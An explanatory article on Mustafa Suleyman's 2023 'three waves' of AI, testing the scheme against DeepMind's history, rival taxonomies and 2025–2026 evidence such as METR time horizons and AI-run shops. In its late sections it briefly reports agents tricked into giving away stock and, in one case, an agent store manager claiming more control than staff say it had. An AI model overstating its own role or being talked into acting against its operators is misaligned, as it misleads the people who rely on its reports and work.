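# Mustafa Suleyman's three waves of AI: classification, generation and interaction

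## What Suleyman claimed in 2023, and what the three waves are

In September 2023, the British entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman divided AI's recent past and near future into three waves. In the first wave, computers learned to classify data, for example to mark an email as spam. In the second, which had brought ChatGPT to the public less than a year earlier, they produce new text, images, sound and code. Suleyman expected a third wave, "interactive AI", in which a person would give a system a general goal and the system would pursue it by operating software and dealing with other people and other AIs. Most such systems are now usually called AI agents.

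### The interview

Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. Google bought the company in 2014. Suleyman ran DeepMind's applied work, later moved to a policy job at Google, and left in 2022 to start Inflection AI with the investor Reid Hoffman and Karén Simonyan, a former DeepMind researcher. Inflection released a chatbot, Pi, in May 2023. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and several of their colleagues. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put Suleyman in charge of a new division, Microsoft AI, which took over the company's Copilot assistant (Nadella, *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*, 2024). Since March 2026 Suleyman has concentrated on building models while Jacob Andreou runs Copilot (Nadella and Suleyman, *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, 2026). Suleyman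 was still chief executive of Microsoft AI on 1 December 2026, according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026).

In September 2023, Suleyman was running a start-up and promoting its chatbot. He was also promoting a book, *The Coming Wave*, whose title refers to a different kind of wave, a cluster of technologies led by AI and synthetic biology. On 15 September, MIT Technology Review published Will Douglas Heaven's interview with him. "The first wave of AI was about classification," Suleyman told Heaven. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had shown that a computer could learn to sort images, video, audio and language. In the generative wave, "you take that input data and produce new data". The third wave would be "the interactive phase". The main passage on the three waves also appears in The Independent's *ChatGPT AI is about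 to be eclipsed by ‘interactive AI’*. In an extract that the Genetic Literacy Project reposted, Suleyman says the user would state a high-level goal and the AI would use "all the tools it has to act on that", talking to people and to other AIs.

The best-known line from the interview, that generative AI is "just a phase", may not be Suleyman's wording. Heaven's introduction, which OODA Loop reposted, gives it as reported speech. Three days after publication, Business Insider's *The next phase in AI is interactive bots that'll carry out tasks* (2023) put Heaven's summary in quotation marks and attributed the words to Suleyman. The slip matters a little because "just a phase" suggests that generative AI will pass, while Suleyman's own account a month later suggests that it won't. Speaking at The Economic Club of New York (2023) on 12 October, he repeated the sequence (models that can label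 data, then models that can predict what comes next, then interaction) and described the third step as a use of the second: "you can use that generative AI to get feedback" from other AIs and from people. On this account, the third wave adds something to generative models and still relies on them. He also mentioned a further phase, already beginning in parallel, in which models would take in any kind of sensor data, so he cannot have meant that each wave ends before the next begins.

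Inflection had a stake in the forecast, because Suleyman told Heaven that the company planned to do interactive AI with Pi. In September 2023, Pi could do none of it. When Pi launched, Kahn (2023) reported in *DeepMind cofounder’s new A.I. chatbot is a good listener* that it could hold a supportive conversation and remember about 100 turns of it, but did not write code or essays and could not carry out tasks. Suleyman called tasks a "secondary phase", after which Pi would become a personal "Chief of Staff". Kahn also named two firms that were already building such assistants for businesses, Adept AI and Qatalog, and noted that ChatGPT could act as one when a user connected it to the right plug-ins. Early versions of the third wave therefore existed before Suleyman named it, so his forecast is better read as a claim that they would come to work well and spread.

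### Classification, generation and interaction

A cancelled flight can illustrate all three kinds of system. An airline emails a passenger to say that it has cancelled their Tuesday morning flight to Lisbon.

A classification system maps an input to one label from a fixed list. It usually does this by computing a probability for every label,

p(label | input),

which reads "the probability of the label, given the input", and then returning the label with the highest value. Engineers train it on examples that already carry the right label, and adjust the numbers inside the network until the right labels get high probabilities. For the airline's email, a classifier in the passenger's mail program might compute 0.96 for "travel disruption", 0.03 for "receipt" and 0.01 for "advertising". The program moves the message to the top of the inbox, and that is all the help the passenger gets. A label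 can still be worth a great deal. Among the DeepMind projects that Suleyman described to The Economic Club of New York was a system that identified some 50 blinding conditions from eye scans as well as consultant ophthalmologists do.

A generative system learns a distribution from its training data, that is, which combinations of words or pixels are likely and which are not, and then draws new samples from that distribution. For text, one quantity does the work:

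p(next word | all the words so far).

The model computes this probability for every word it knows. The software picks a word, with likelier words standing a better chance, adds it to the text and runs the model again. (Real systems use tokens, which are often fragments of words.) After "My flight to Lisbon has been", the word "cancelled" might get 0.7, "delayed" 0.2 and "delicious" almost nothing. Predicting one word at a time sounds too modest a skill for writing a whole letter, but the probability of a complete text is the product of these single steps:

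p(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

A model that gets every factor right has therefore learned the distribution of whole texts. Many image generators instead start from random noise and remove it in stages, but they also produce a new sample. In the passenger's case, "all the words so far" includes the airline's email and the request "write a reply asking for a new flight or a refund". The model produces a polite draft, which has no effect until the passenger sends it.

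Interactive AI, in Suleyman's sense, starts from a goal and produces actions. At each step the system chooses according to

p(action | goal, everything that has happened so far),

the action has some effect outside the system, and the result of that action joins "everything that has happened so far" before the next choice. A text generator also feeds its own output back in, word by word. What is new in the agent's case is that part of the input at each step comes from the world, as a consequence of what the system did a moment earlier.

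A language model can only output text, so it cannot open a website by itself. Developers get around this with an ordinary program that connects the model to other software. They give the model a list of tools with a description of each. When the model outputs a request in the specified format (a tool call), the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input.

The passenger tells the agent to get them to Lisbon by six on Tuesday evening, spend no more than €300, and ask before paying for anything. The model writes a plan, which might be to try the airline's free rebooking first and look at other carriers if that fails. Its first tool call is a request to the airline's booking system for free alternatives. The program sends the request, and the system returns one seat, on Wednesday. That misses the deadline, so the model calls a flight search, which returns three options: €410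 arriving at noon, €260 arriving at 15:40, and €190 arriving at 19:30. Only the €260 flight meets both the deadline and the budget. The agent doesn't have permission to pay for it, so it stops and asks the passenger.

Suppose the passenger approves. The model issues the payment call, but the booking site returns an error because the fare has risen to €320. An agent receives the error message as input, so it can search again or ask the passenger whether €320 is acceptable, whereas a system that had only written out a list of steps at the start would be stuck. Once the agent has a ticket, it might email the hotel about the later arrival and claim the refund from the airline's chatbot. The hotel staff and the chatbot are examples of the "other people" and "other AIs" in Suleyman's description. When the agent has completed every part of the goal, it reports back and stops.

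The approval step is safer when the surrounding program enforces it than when "ask me before you pay" is only a sentence in the model's instructions. The passenger then depends on the model to follow that sentence. If the program instead holds back every payment call until the passenger presses a button, the model can't pay without approval, as long as it has no other way to pay.

Suleyman gave The Economic Club of New York an office version of the same loop. He told the audience that existing chatbots work in one shot, with one question and one answer. Their successors would take an abstract goal and produce a series of actions consistent with one another over time. For example, they would write a text, make an image, email both to a colleague, take in the colleague's comments, revise and send again. Consistency over time is the hard part. If an agent gets each step right 95 per cent of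 the time, and never notices or repairs a mistake, it completes a ten-step task only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The mistakes also do more harm than in the earlier waves. A passenger can retrieve a mislabelled email from the wrong folder or delete a bad draft, but loses the money spent on a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day.

### Four claims that can come apart

Suleyman ran several assertions together in a few sentences, and some of them could be true while others are false.

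One claim is historical, that classification came first and generation followed. This order is plausible as an account of what the industry was selling and the public was noticing, but shakier as an account of what researchers had built. In the same October talk, Suleyman described a poorly fitting example from his own career, a DeepMind program published in 2013 that learned to play Atari games. It took actions to raise its score years before anyone spoke of a generative wave. Other writers divide the history of AI quite differently.

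Suleyman also forecast that action would come next. He gave no date in the September interview. In October he gave a rough one in terms of computing power, saying that models would probably manage strings of actions within "the next two orders of magnitude", meaning up to a hundredfold increase. That is two generations of models, by his estimate that each used about ten times the computation of the one before. His wording allows a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, AI systems will call other software to get things done, which a few already did in 2023. On the strong reading, a system given a "general, high-level goal" will work out the steps for itself, including the ones that involve strangers. Suleyman had his own demanding standard for this ability, the "modern Turing test", in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform.

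Suleyman also claimed that talking will replace clicking and typing. "Conversation is the future interface," he told Heaven, and he gave the third wave as the reason he had long bet on it. But an AI's ability to act doesn't depend on a conversational interface, or the reverse. Pi in 2023 could converse but not act, and an agent could begin work when the airline's email arrives, without a word from the passenger, and ask for approval with a button. It is also unclear whether "talk" means speech. Suleyman contrasts it with typing, which suggests that it does, yet Pi's users could type to it. A looser reading, that people will state what they want in ordinary language by voice or keyboard, fits the rest of his argument better and makes the prediction much easier to satisfy.

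Suleyman's last and grandest claim was about the significance of interactive AI. "Technology today is static," he told Heaven, and does more or less what its user tells it to do. Interactive AI would be "animated", with a kind of agency, which he called "a step change in the history of our species". Taken at face value, the contrast is too sharp, because autopilots and share-trading programs were acting on the world without step-by-step instructions long before 2023. But they work within one narrow task that engineers have specified in advance. The passenger's agent gets its task in a sentence, with no instructions for what to do when the fare changes. If there is a step change, it is this combination of an open-ended goal and a free choice of means. Agency also doesn't have to mean independence. Suleyman told The Economic Club of New York that highly capable AIs would not necessarily have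 autonomy, and that with the right engineering they could remain tools that people direct to specific purposes.

Suleyman had already made this point in passing in September, when he said the technology would have "the potential freedom, if you give it, to take actions". So people grant the system its agency by deciding which tools to connect, how much money it can spend and which actions need approval. Confino (2023), in *AI's existential threat is a 'completely bonkers distraction'*, reported that Suleyman, when asked about the risks, spoke of boundaries and suggested that letting an AI update its own code might need a licence. Microsoft has since attached a similar condition to its products, which Nadella and Suleyman's announcement describes as carrying out multi-step tasks "with clear user control points".

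It is less clear who "you" refers to. The passenger gives the agent permission to write to the hotel, but the clerk who handles the message gave none, and the developer who chose the agent's tools had already decided much of what it could do. Permission can also cover one action or a whole class of them. A passenger tired of approving fares can tell the agent to spend up to €300 on any future cancellation without asking. The next time a flight is cancelled, the agent will pay before the passenger has seen the email.

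## Is interactive AI a separate kind of AI?

Published criticism of Suleyman's three waves seems scarce. The press mostly repeated the scheme. Thubron's *DeepMind co-founder predicts "third wave" of AI*, for example, described it and added a joke about Skynet, the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films. Researchers who define AI agents, or grade how independently they work, were not responding to Suleyman, but their distinctions and DeepMind's own history can be used to test his scheme.

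### Systems that acted before ChatGPT

ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Nine years earlier, in December 2013, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presented DeepMind's Atari program, which had learned seven video games from the pixels on the screen. Depending on the game, it could choose among 4 to 18 actions at each step. A neural network estimated a value for every one of them:

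Q(situation, action) = expected value of [reward now + γ × highest Q in the next situation].

The situation is the last four frames of the game, the reward is the change in the score, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes points count for less the later they come. The program usually took the action with the highest value. During training it also moved at random, always at first and later one time in ten, so that it would try actions it had undervalued. It beat earlier learning methods on six of the seven games and an expert human player on three. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a few Atari games were hard to play well, but a 2020 paper reported success in 57 games altogether.

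DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, also took actions. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained one kind of network to propose moves and another to judge positions, using expert human games and then games the program played against itself. A search procedure used both kinds of network to look ahead. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016. If the third wave consists of systems that take actions, it had begun before the second wave, generative AI.

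Suleyman can fairly reply that these were closed games. The rules fixed the legal moves, and the score or final position defined success, so nobody had to describe AlphaGo's goal in words. In his third wave, a system starts with a goal in ordinary language and no list of legal moves.

But some early systems acted in the open world too. In Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017), John Launchbury, then an office director at DARPA, the US military's research agency, described a ship that could spend a couple of months at sea without human directions, navigating sea lanes and working out what other vessels were doing. However, the ship could only do a ship's job. Ordinary users couldn't give these older systems a new kind of task by describing it in a sentence. That required good language models, so Suleyman has the order right on this narrower point.

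### Generation inside the agent

Agents still run on those language models, so "phase" is the wrong word if it implies that generative AI ends. Suleyman's account in October 2023 already implied this, and he has since played down even the technical difference between generating and acting. In Madrona's *IA Summit 2024 Fireside Chat* (2024), held in October 2024, he said that actions were "fundamentally the same problem space" as text, images, audio and video, if developers could get enough data. That month, in Masters of Scale's *Is AI a new species?*, he described the data as "trajectories of actions" that run from a browser to the desktop and on to a phone. A model trained on such records predicts the next click much as a chatbot predicts the next word. In March 2025, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said that even for systems that reason and act, the basic technology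 was still to "predict the next token" (transcript in Rev's *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2025)).

Interaction and generation also depend on classification, the first wave. Predicting the next word is a classification problem in which the labels are all the words in the vocabulary. A text generator solves this problem repeatedly, and an agent passes some of the resulting text to other software as commands. One language model can therefore label an email, draft the reply and send it.

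The Atari player fits this picture less well. Its network scored a fixed list of options, as a classifier does, but it learned from rewards rather than from examples labeled with the right answer. Developers now train language models with rewards too. Huang described training in which a model gets hundreds of attempts at a problem with a known answer and is rewarded as it does better. Today's agents therefore come from two lines of research, text prediction and learning from rewards, and the three-wave sequence leaves out the second.

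A defender can answer that a wave names what people mostly use AI for, regardless of the underlying technology. Others have used the word in this way. Lee (2018), in *The Four Waves of A.I.*, wrote that his waves were "happening simultaneously, but with different starting points and velocity". Launchbury said that the rule-based programs of DARPA's first wave were still important, and that such programs had just done well at finding security flaws in a DARPA contest. If Suleyman's waves are like these, generation can continue during the third wave without contradicting his account. But then showing that agents exist would not be enough to confirm the third wave. That would require evidence that people mainly use AI to get things done.

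### Three hard cases

Suleyman sorts his first two waves by what the system produces, such as a label or a new paragraph, and his third by what the system is allowed to do with its output. An agent also produces text, or clicks, but these have effects, and a person does not have to approve each one.

The term "interactive" also doesn't distinguish agency from autonomy. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) use "agency" to mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends partly on the available tools, and "autonomy" to mean how far developers have designed the system to run without its user. A program that has only a calculator but works through sums all day unsupervised has less agency and more autonomy than an agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback.

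A spam filter that deletes mail belongs to the first wave because its output is a label, yet it acts without asking and can destroy a message its owner needed. Feng and colleagues' broad definition counts the filter as an agent because it is software that contains an AI model and takes actions in some environment. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, proposes a stricter definition. An agent must have a lasting and measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through several planned steps, and keep a record of the state of its environment from one interaction to the next. The filter meets the first requirement but not the second, so it is not an agent under Bent's definition.

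A chatbot that searches the web fails for a different reason. It chooses a query, reads the results and may search again, but it doesn't change the web, so it lacks the lasting effect Bent requires. Feng and colleagues, however, count fetching information from a website as an agent's action. The companies' own definitions don't settle the matter either. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's, under which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The chatbot meets Anthropic's definition only if the model, rather than a fixed script, decides when to search, and whether it meets OpenAI's depends on whether answering a question is a task.

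A coding agent belongs to both the generation and interaction waves. It writes new code, which is generation, and then runs the code, reads the error messages and tries again, which is interaction. It can pass Bent's three tests easily. Its autonomy depends on its settings. Feng and colleagues name their five levels of autonomy after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A programmer who asks for one suggestion at a time is an operator. If the same model works alone all afternoon and stops only to ask before deleting a database, the programmer is an approver. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these levels to judge how risky a company's agents are, and traces graded automation back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work.

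The best candidate for a single measure that orders all three waves is how much of the job the system leaves to the user. A label on the airline's email leaves the passenger nearly everything to do, a draft reply leaves them to send it and deal with the answer, and an agent may leave them one payment to approve. The spam filter is a counterexample, because it finishes its whole job unaided and is still a classifier. To account for it, the measure would have to count the variety of jobs that a person can hand over whole. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's 2025 definition of an agent, which *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) adopts, includes a similar condition, requiring goal-directed actions "across multiple domains, with limited external control". That excludes the spam filter, the Atari player and DARPA's ship, and comes close to what Suleyman seems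 to have meant. It also makes interactive AI a matter of degree, since nobody has said how many domains are enough.

### Other ways to divide AI

Suleyman's was not the first set of waves, and the rival schemes put the boundaries in other places because they sort by other things.

DARPA's three waves group AI systems by where they get their knowledge. In the first, experts write down rules, as tax accountants do for the program TurboTax. In the second, engineers train statistical models on data. Systems in the third would build models that explain what they perceive. A program could then list the ears, paws and fur as its reasons for recognising a cat, and could learn from one or two examples where older systems needed tens of thousands. Classification AI and generative AI both belong to the second wave, because both learn statistically. Systems that act have no wave of their own, and Launchbury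 put chess programs in the first wave and the self-navigating ship in the second.

Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former president of Google China, sorted AI applications mainly by their data. Internet AI learns from clicks and purchases, business AI from company records, and perception AI from cameras, microphones and other sensors. For his fourth wave, autonomous AI, which covers self-driving cars and robots, Lee switched from sorting by data to sorting by action, just as Suleyman switches from output to action. *The Era of AI* (Lee, 2020) dates the four waves to 1998, 2004, 2011 and 2015. Lee, writing before ChatGPT, included no generative wave and went straight from perception to action.

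OpenAI's five levels rank AI systems by how much work they can take over. The company showed them to its staff in July 2024, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving*. Level 1 is chatbots, and level 2 is "reasoners", which solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools. Level 3 is "agents", which can spend several days acting for a user. Level 4 systems can innovate, and level 5 systems can do the work of a whole organisation. OpenAI put reasoning between talking and acting, a step that Suleyman's scheme lacks. Huang later called reasoning the foundation of agentic AI. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) pointed out that the levels don't mention systems that act on their own initiative. OpenAI's agents, like Suleyman's, start from something a person wants.

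Huang's sequence is the closest to Suleyman's. In his March 2025 speech, perception AI (which recognises images and speech) came first, followed by generative AI, agentic AI and then physical AI, which understands properties such as friction and inertia and can run robots. The first three stages match Suleyman's almost one for one. The last is defined by where the system acts, so Huang mixes criteria even more freely than Suleyman does. His list also varied. In a speech two months earlier, which NVIDIA (2025) summarised, he went directly from generative AI to physical AI, although the company's own *CES 2025 Highlights Deck* (2025) put agentic AI between them.

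Each of these forecasters had a stake in the last stage. DARPA was about to fund contextual reasoning, and announced more than $2 billion for it (DARPA, 2018). OpenAI planned to show its levels to investors. Huang, whose company sells the chips, told his audience that each wave "opens up new market opportunities for all of us" and that agentic AI needed some 100 times more computation than people had expected a year before. Inflection's plans for Pi gave Suleyman a similar reason to predict that interaction would come next. These interests do not make the forecasts wrong, but they are a reason to treat the schemes as plans as much as histories.

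### From "interactive" to "agentic"

Suleyman's name for the third wave didn't last. "Agent" is a much older term, which Bent traces in AI research to a 1973 paper. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) credits the psychologist Albert Bandura with popularising the adjective "agentic" in 1986, as a word for people who direct their own lives, and dates its use for AI to the 2020s. By October 2024 Suleyman himself was talking of an "agentic future". In January 2025 Fortune (2025) answered the question "What comes after generative AI?" with "Agentive AI" in the heading and "Agentic AI" in the text beneath it.

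"Interactive" was probably always a weak name, because people had been calling websites and museum displays interactive for decades, and ChatGPT already interacted with its users. Its one advantage was that it drew attention to the other people and AIs that the system would deal with, whereas a program can be "agentic" alone with a folder of files. "Agentic", the word that prevailed, hasn't turned out to be precise either. Bent complains that people use "agent" and "agentic" interchangeably, and quotes a 1995 warning by the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings that "agent" might become a "noise term".

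Suleyman later found a better way to describe the difference. In the Madrona conversation he spoke of IQ, meaning mainly accuracy and the ability to follow instructions, EQ, or emotional intelligence, and AQ, the "actions quotient". AQ is "the extent to which it can use tools, communicate with other AIs" and reason before it answers. Memory would tie the three together. AQ describes much the same ability as interactive AI, but a system can have more or less of it, alongside IQ and EQ. A chatbot can have a high EQ and hardly any AQ, as Pi did in 2023. These scales avoid the problem of mixed criteria because nobody has to decide which wave a coding agent belongs to. Lassiter and Bent similarly use five dimensions: interaction with the environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and consistency over time.

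His other phrase from 2024, "digital species", suggests instead that interactive AI is a separate kind. Suleyman told Masters of Scale that he had chosen the metaphor because models would see what their users see, hear what they hear and act for them, and because it framed the question of containment correctly. He granted that AI would ultimately differ from the familiar thing people compared it to. The phrase may be useful as a warning, but it is misleading as a classification. Animals of different species differ in how they are built, while a developer can turn a chatbot into an agent by connecting it to a browser and a payment service, and can reverse the change by disconnecting them.

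## Has the forecast come true?

Two months before he named the third wave, Suleyman proposed a way to tell when it had arrived. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (2023), he argued that Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation, was close to useless because chatbots could nearly pass it. He wanted to test what an AI can achieve in the world. He called a system that could pass "artificial capable intelligence" (ACI), meaning AI that achieves complex goals with minimal oversight, and placed it between the chatbots of 2023 and artificial general intelligence.

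### The million-dollar test

An AI passes the "modern Turing test" if it starts with $100,000 and makes $1 million within a few months by selling on a retail web platform. It would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers and shippers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. People would still approve some decisions, open the bank account and sign the papers. In September 2023 Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Suleyman for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, said the task sounded superhuman. Suleyman answered that he had only called it plausible "with minor human oversight", and that this "cheeky addition" mattered a great deal. The amount of oversight matters because a person who approves every product, price and contract is running the business. Suleyman never said how many approvals an AI could need and still pass.

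He thought such a system "could be as little as two years away", which made July 2025 the earliest date. Text and image generation already worked, and programs such as AutoGPT could chain a language model's tasks together. One missing ingredient was hierarchical planning, the ability to break a goal into subgoals and fit them together. To sell lamps in November, for example, an agent must order them in September, so it needs a finished design in August. Another was reliable memory. Without it, the agent might lose track in week ten of what it agreed with a supplier in week two. It would also need accurate, current data on things like components and shipping.

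As a measurement, the test has serious faults. Profit depends on luck and the state of the market as well as on ability. Imagine an agent with no business sense that takes the $100,000 to a perfectly fair casino and bets until it has either $1 million or nothing. Fair bets leave the expected sum unchanged, so

p(success) × $1,000,000 = $100,000,

and the agent succeeds 10 per cent of the time. Out of a hundred such agents, about ten would become millionaires. Suleyman's retail platform rules out the casino, but an agent that spends its whole budget on one fashionable gadget is making a similar bet. One success therefore proves little, especially if nobody hears about the failures.

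A failure proves little either, because most people would fail, including many competent shopkeepers. An agent that could dependably turn $100,000 into $130,000 would also fail, but its owner could run a thousand copies, which might change retail far more than a single lucky success would. A better test would give the same sum to many agents and many people and compare the typical results.

Suleyman wanted a warning sign that companies could hand over large parts of their business to AI, and said he was not trying to measure intelligence as such. But less dramatic tests have been more informative as warnings, too.

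### Longer tasks and paid projects

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures how long a task an agent can complete. It uses tasks that people have also done, rates each by how long they took, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

p(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β).

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the "time horizon", the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Task length is measured in human time, so an agent with a one-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a job that takes a person an hour.

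In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that it was up to 27 hours by November 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimate that it doubles about every 3.6 months. Three months of full-time work by one person is about 480 hours, so if the trend held, the horizon would match the length of Suleyman's test in about 15 months, in early 2028.

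That sum holds only if running a business resembles METR's tasks, and mostly it doesn't. Training with rewards works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays METR's results on tasks that call for judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Predicting which lamp will sell is probably more like these tasks than like fixing a bug.

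The trend in METR's data is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the calculation to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, turning 27 hours into 12 or 62.

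Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further, arguing that such charts badly overstate what AI can do in real work. He compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about tasks inside the companies. One extrapolation from METR's data gave a horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026 at an 80 per cent success rate. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). METR did not measure the 26.7-hour horizon, and the companies' data may include tasks that nobody could have completed. But even if these problems accounted for nine-tenths of the gap, a more than tenfold difference would remain.

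The Remote Labor Index (Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of this problem by using real freelance jobs, such as designing a building or animating a video. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the collection contains 240 projects in 23 fields, representing over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000. The average project therefore took a professional at least 25 hours and paid around $580. An agent succeeds only if it completes the whole job to the standard a client would expect from a professional.

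In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects, or 6 of the 240. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The centre had also improved the scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools, so the gain was not all due to the model. In November Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent, or about 99 projects, for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

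This is the best evidence that Suleyman was right about the direction of AI and nearly right about the speed. Still, Fable 5.2 fell short on almost six projects in ten. In every project, a client had already decided what to order, whereas the modern Turing test requires the agent to find customers.

### Vending machines and a shop

Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, has given agents jobs much closer to the one Suleyman described. In 2025 it installed a vending machine in Anthropic's office for an AI agent to run as a business. The agent was meant to work without human input, Lichtenberg (2026) recalls in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. In the first phase of the experiment, called Project Vend, the agent could find suppliers, answer requests, set prices and manage stock, but it didn't make a profit. Its mistakes added up, and customers exploited its discounts.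 Business improved in a second phase, but IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that the experimenters had introduced a newer model, revised instructions, extra tools and new roles all at once, so nobody can tell which of them helped.

A trial at the Wall Street Journal went worse. One agent ran a kiosk in the newspaper's offices and a second acted as its chief executive. They started with $1,000, and according to Futurism, purchases including a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish bankrupted the business. The journalists had also got the kiosk agent to give away its stock.

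Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine for a year. The model starts with $500, and its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists difficulties such as dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. TechFeed reports that a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and that Claude Opus 5 led the table in July 2026 with an average of $11,181.87. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a leader in late 2025, had finished with $5,478.

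Gemini therefore multiplied its money about 11 times and Opus 5 about 22 times, more than the 10 times Suleyman's test requires. But his test starts with 200 times as much money, takes place in a real market, and allows a few months instead of a year. Large multiples are easier to reach from a small sum because one vending machine can serve only so many customers. To grow $100,000 at the same rate, an agent would need 200 machines in equally good places. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000 a year in the simulation. Opus 5 reached less than a fifth of that, and even $63,000 is far below the $1 million Suleyman's test requires.

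The closest thing to a real attempt is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. In April 2026 its owners gave $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna had advertised jobs, held interviews and hired staff, but had also made scheduling mistakes and placed large unnecessary orders. Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders correctly thought unlikely. By September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 and sales were far below the cost of running the model, according to an SFGate reporter's account in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

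This differed somewhat from Suleyman's test, because nobody asked Luna for a tenfold return and a physical shop has rent and wages that a web shop can avoid. It is also unclear how much Luna ran. In an interview with Sherwood News, it claimed to make the strategic decisions and to handle hiring, purchasing and pricing. The SFGate reporter wrote that people still had to rubber-stamp its decisions, and a clerk, Felix Carson, told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist.

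Memory, one of the ingredients Suleyman said were missing, was still unreliable. When an employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, Luna, the AI store manager, had to be reminded of a staff policy it had written, as Stan (2026) describes in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Luna then recommended dismissal. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that people reviewed and carried out the decision, and adds that agents have trouble acting without a direct prompt.

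Luna's cost problem is not unique. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days and that its AI bill often equals or exceeds the day's revenue.

The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis nevertheless argues, in Metatrends' *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously*, that AI is already passing the test. His only example is Truth Terminal, an AI agent that the researcher Andy Ayrey released on the social network X in 2024. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin. The agent began promoting a "meme coin", a cryptocurrency that attracts buyers through jokes and enthusiasm, and its wallet grew to more than $1 million.

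A twentyfold gain is more than Suleyman asked for, but Truth Terminal had no product, manufacturer or shop. The gain came from other people bidding up the price of a coin, so it is a good example of luck that the test can't separate from skill. There seems to be no documented case of an agent passing the test on Suleyman's terms, 17 months after the earliest date he gave.

### Suleyman's later forecasts, and Pi

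Suleyman doesn't appear to think anyone has passed either. Telecomlive's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman has a 'test' for Sam Altman* quotes a post on X in which he, as head of Microsoft AI, called ACI "the next big milestone I'm watching for". This time he asked whether an agent could "legally" turn $100,000 into $1 million, and left out the retail platform and the deadline. He presumably still had a deadline in mind, since an agent could otherwise pass by putting the money in an index fund for 30 years at 8 per cent a year.

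In December 2025 Suleyman told Bloomberg that Copilot Actions, a Microsoft agent that clicks and types in a user's browser, was still in "dev mode" and not generally available. He said it could buy the wrong thing but always asked permission before the next action. He expected it to work within 6 to 12 months, or 18 at worst, and was "pretty certain" that his interviewer would be able to use an agent to buy presents by the following Christmas, which is this month. This is a much smaller forecast than his 2023 one, in which an agent would design products, have them made and sell them at a large profit.

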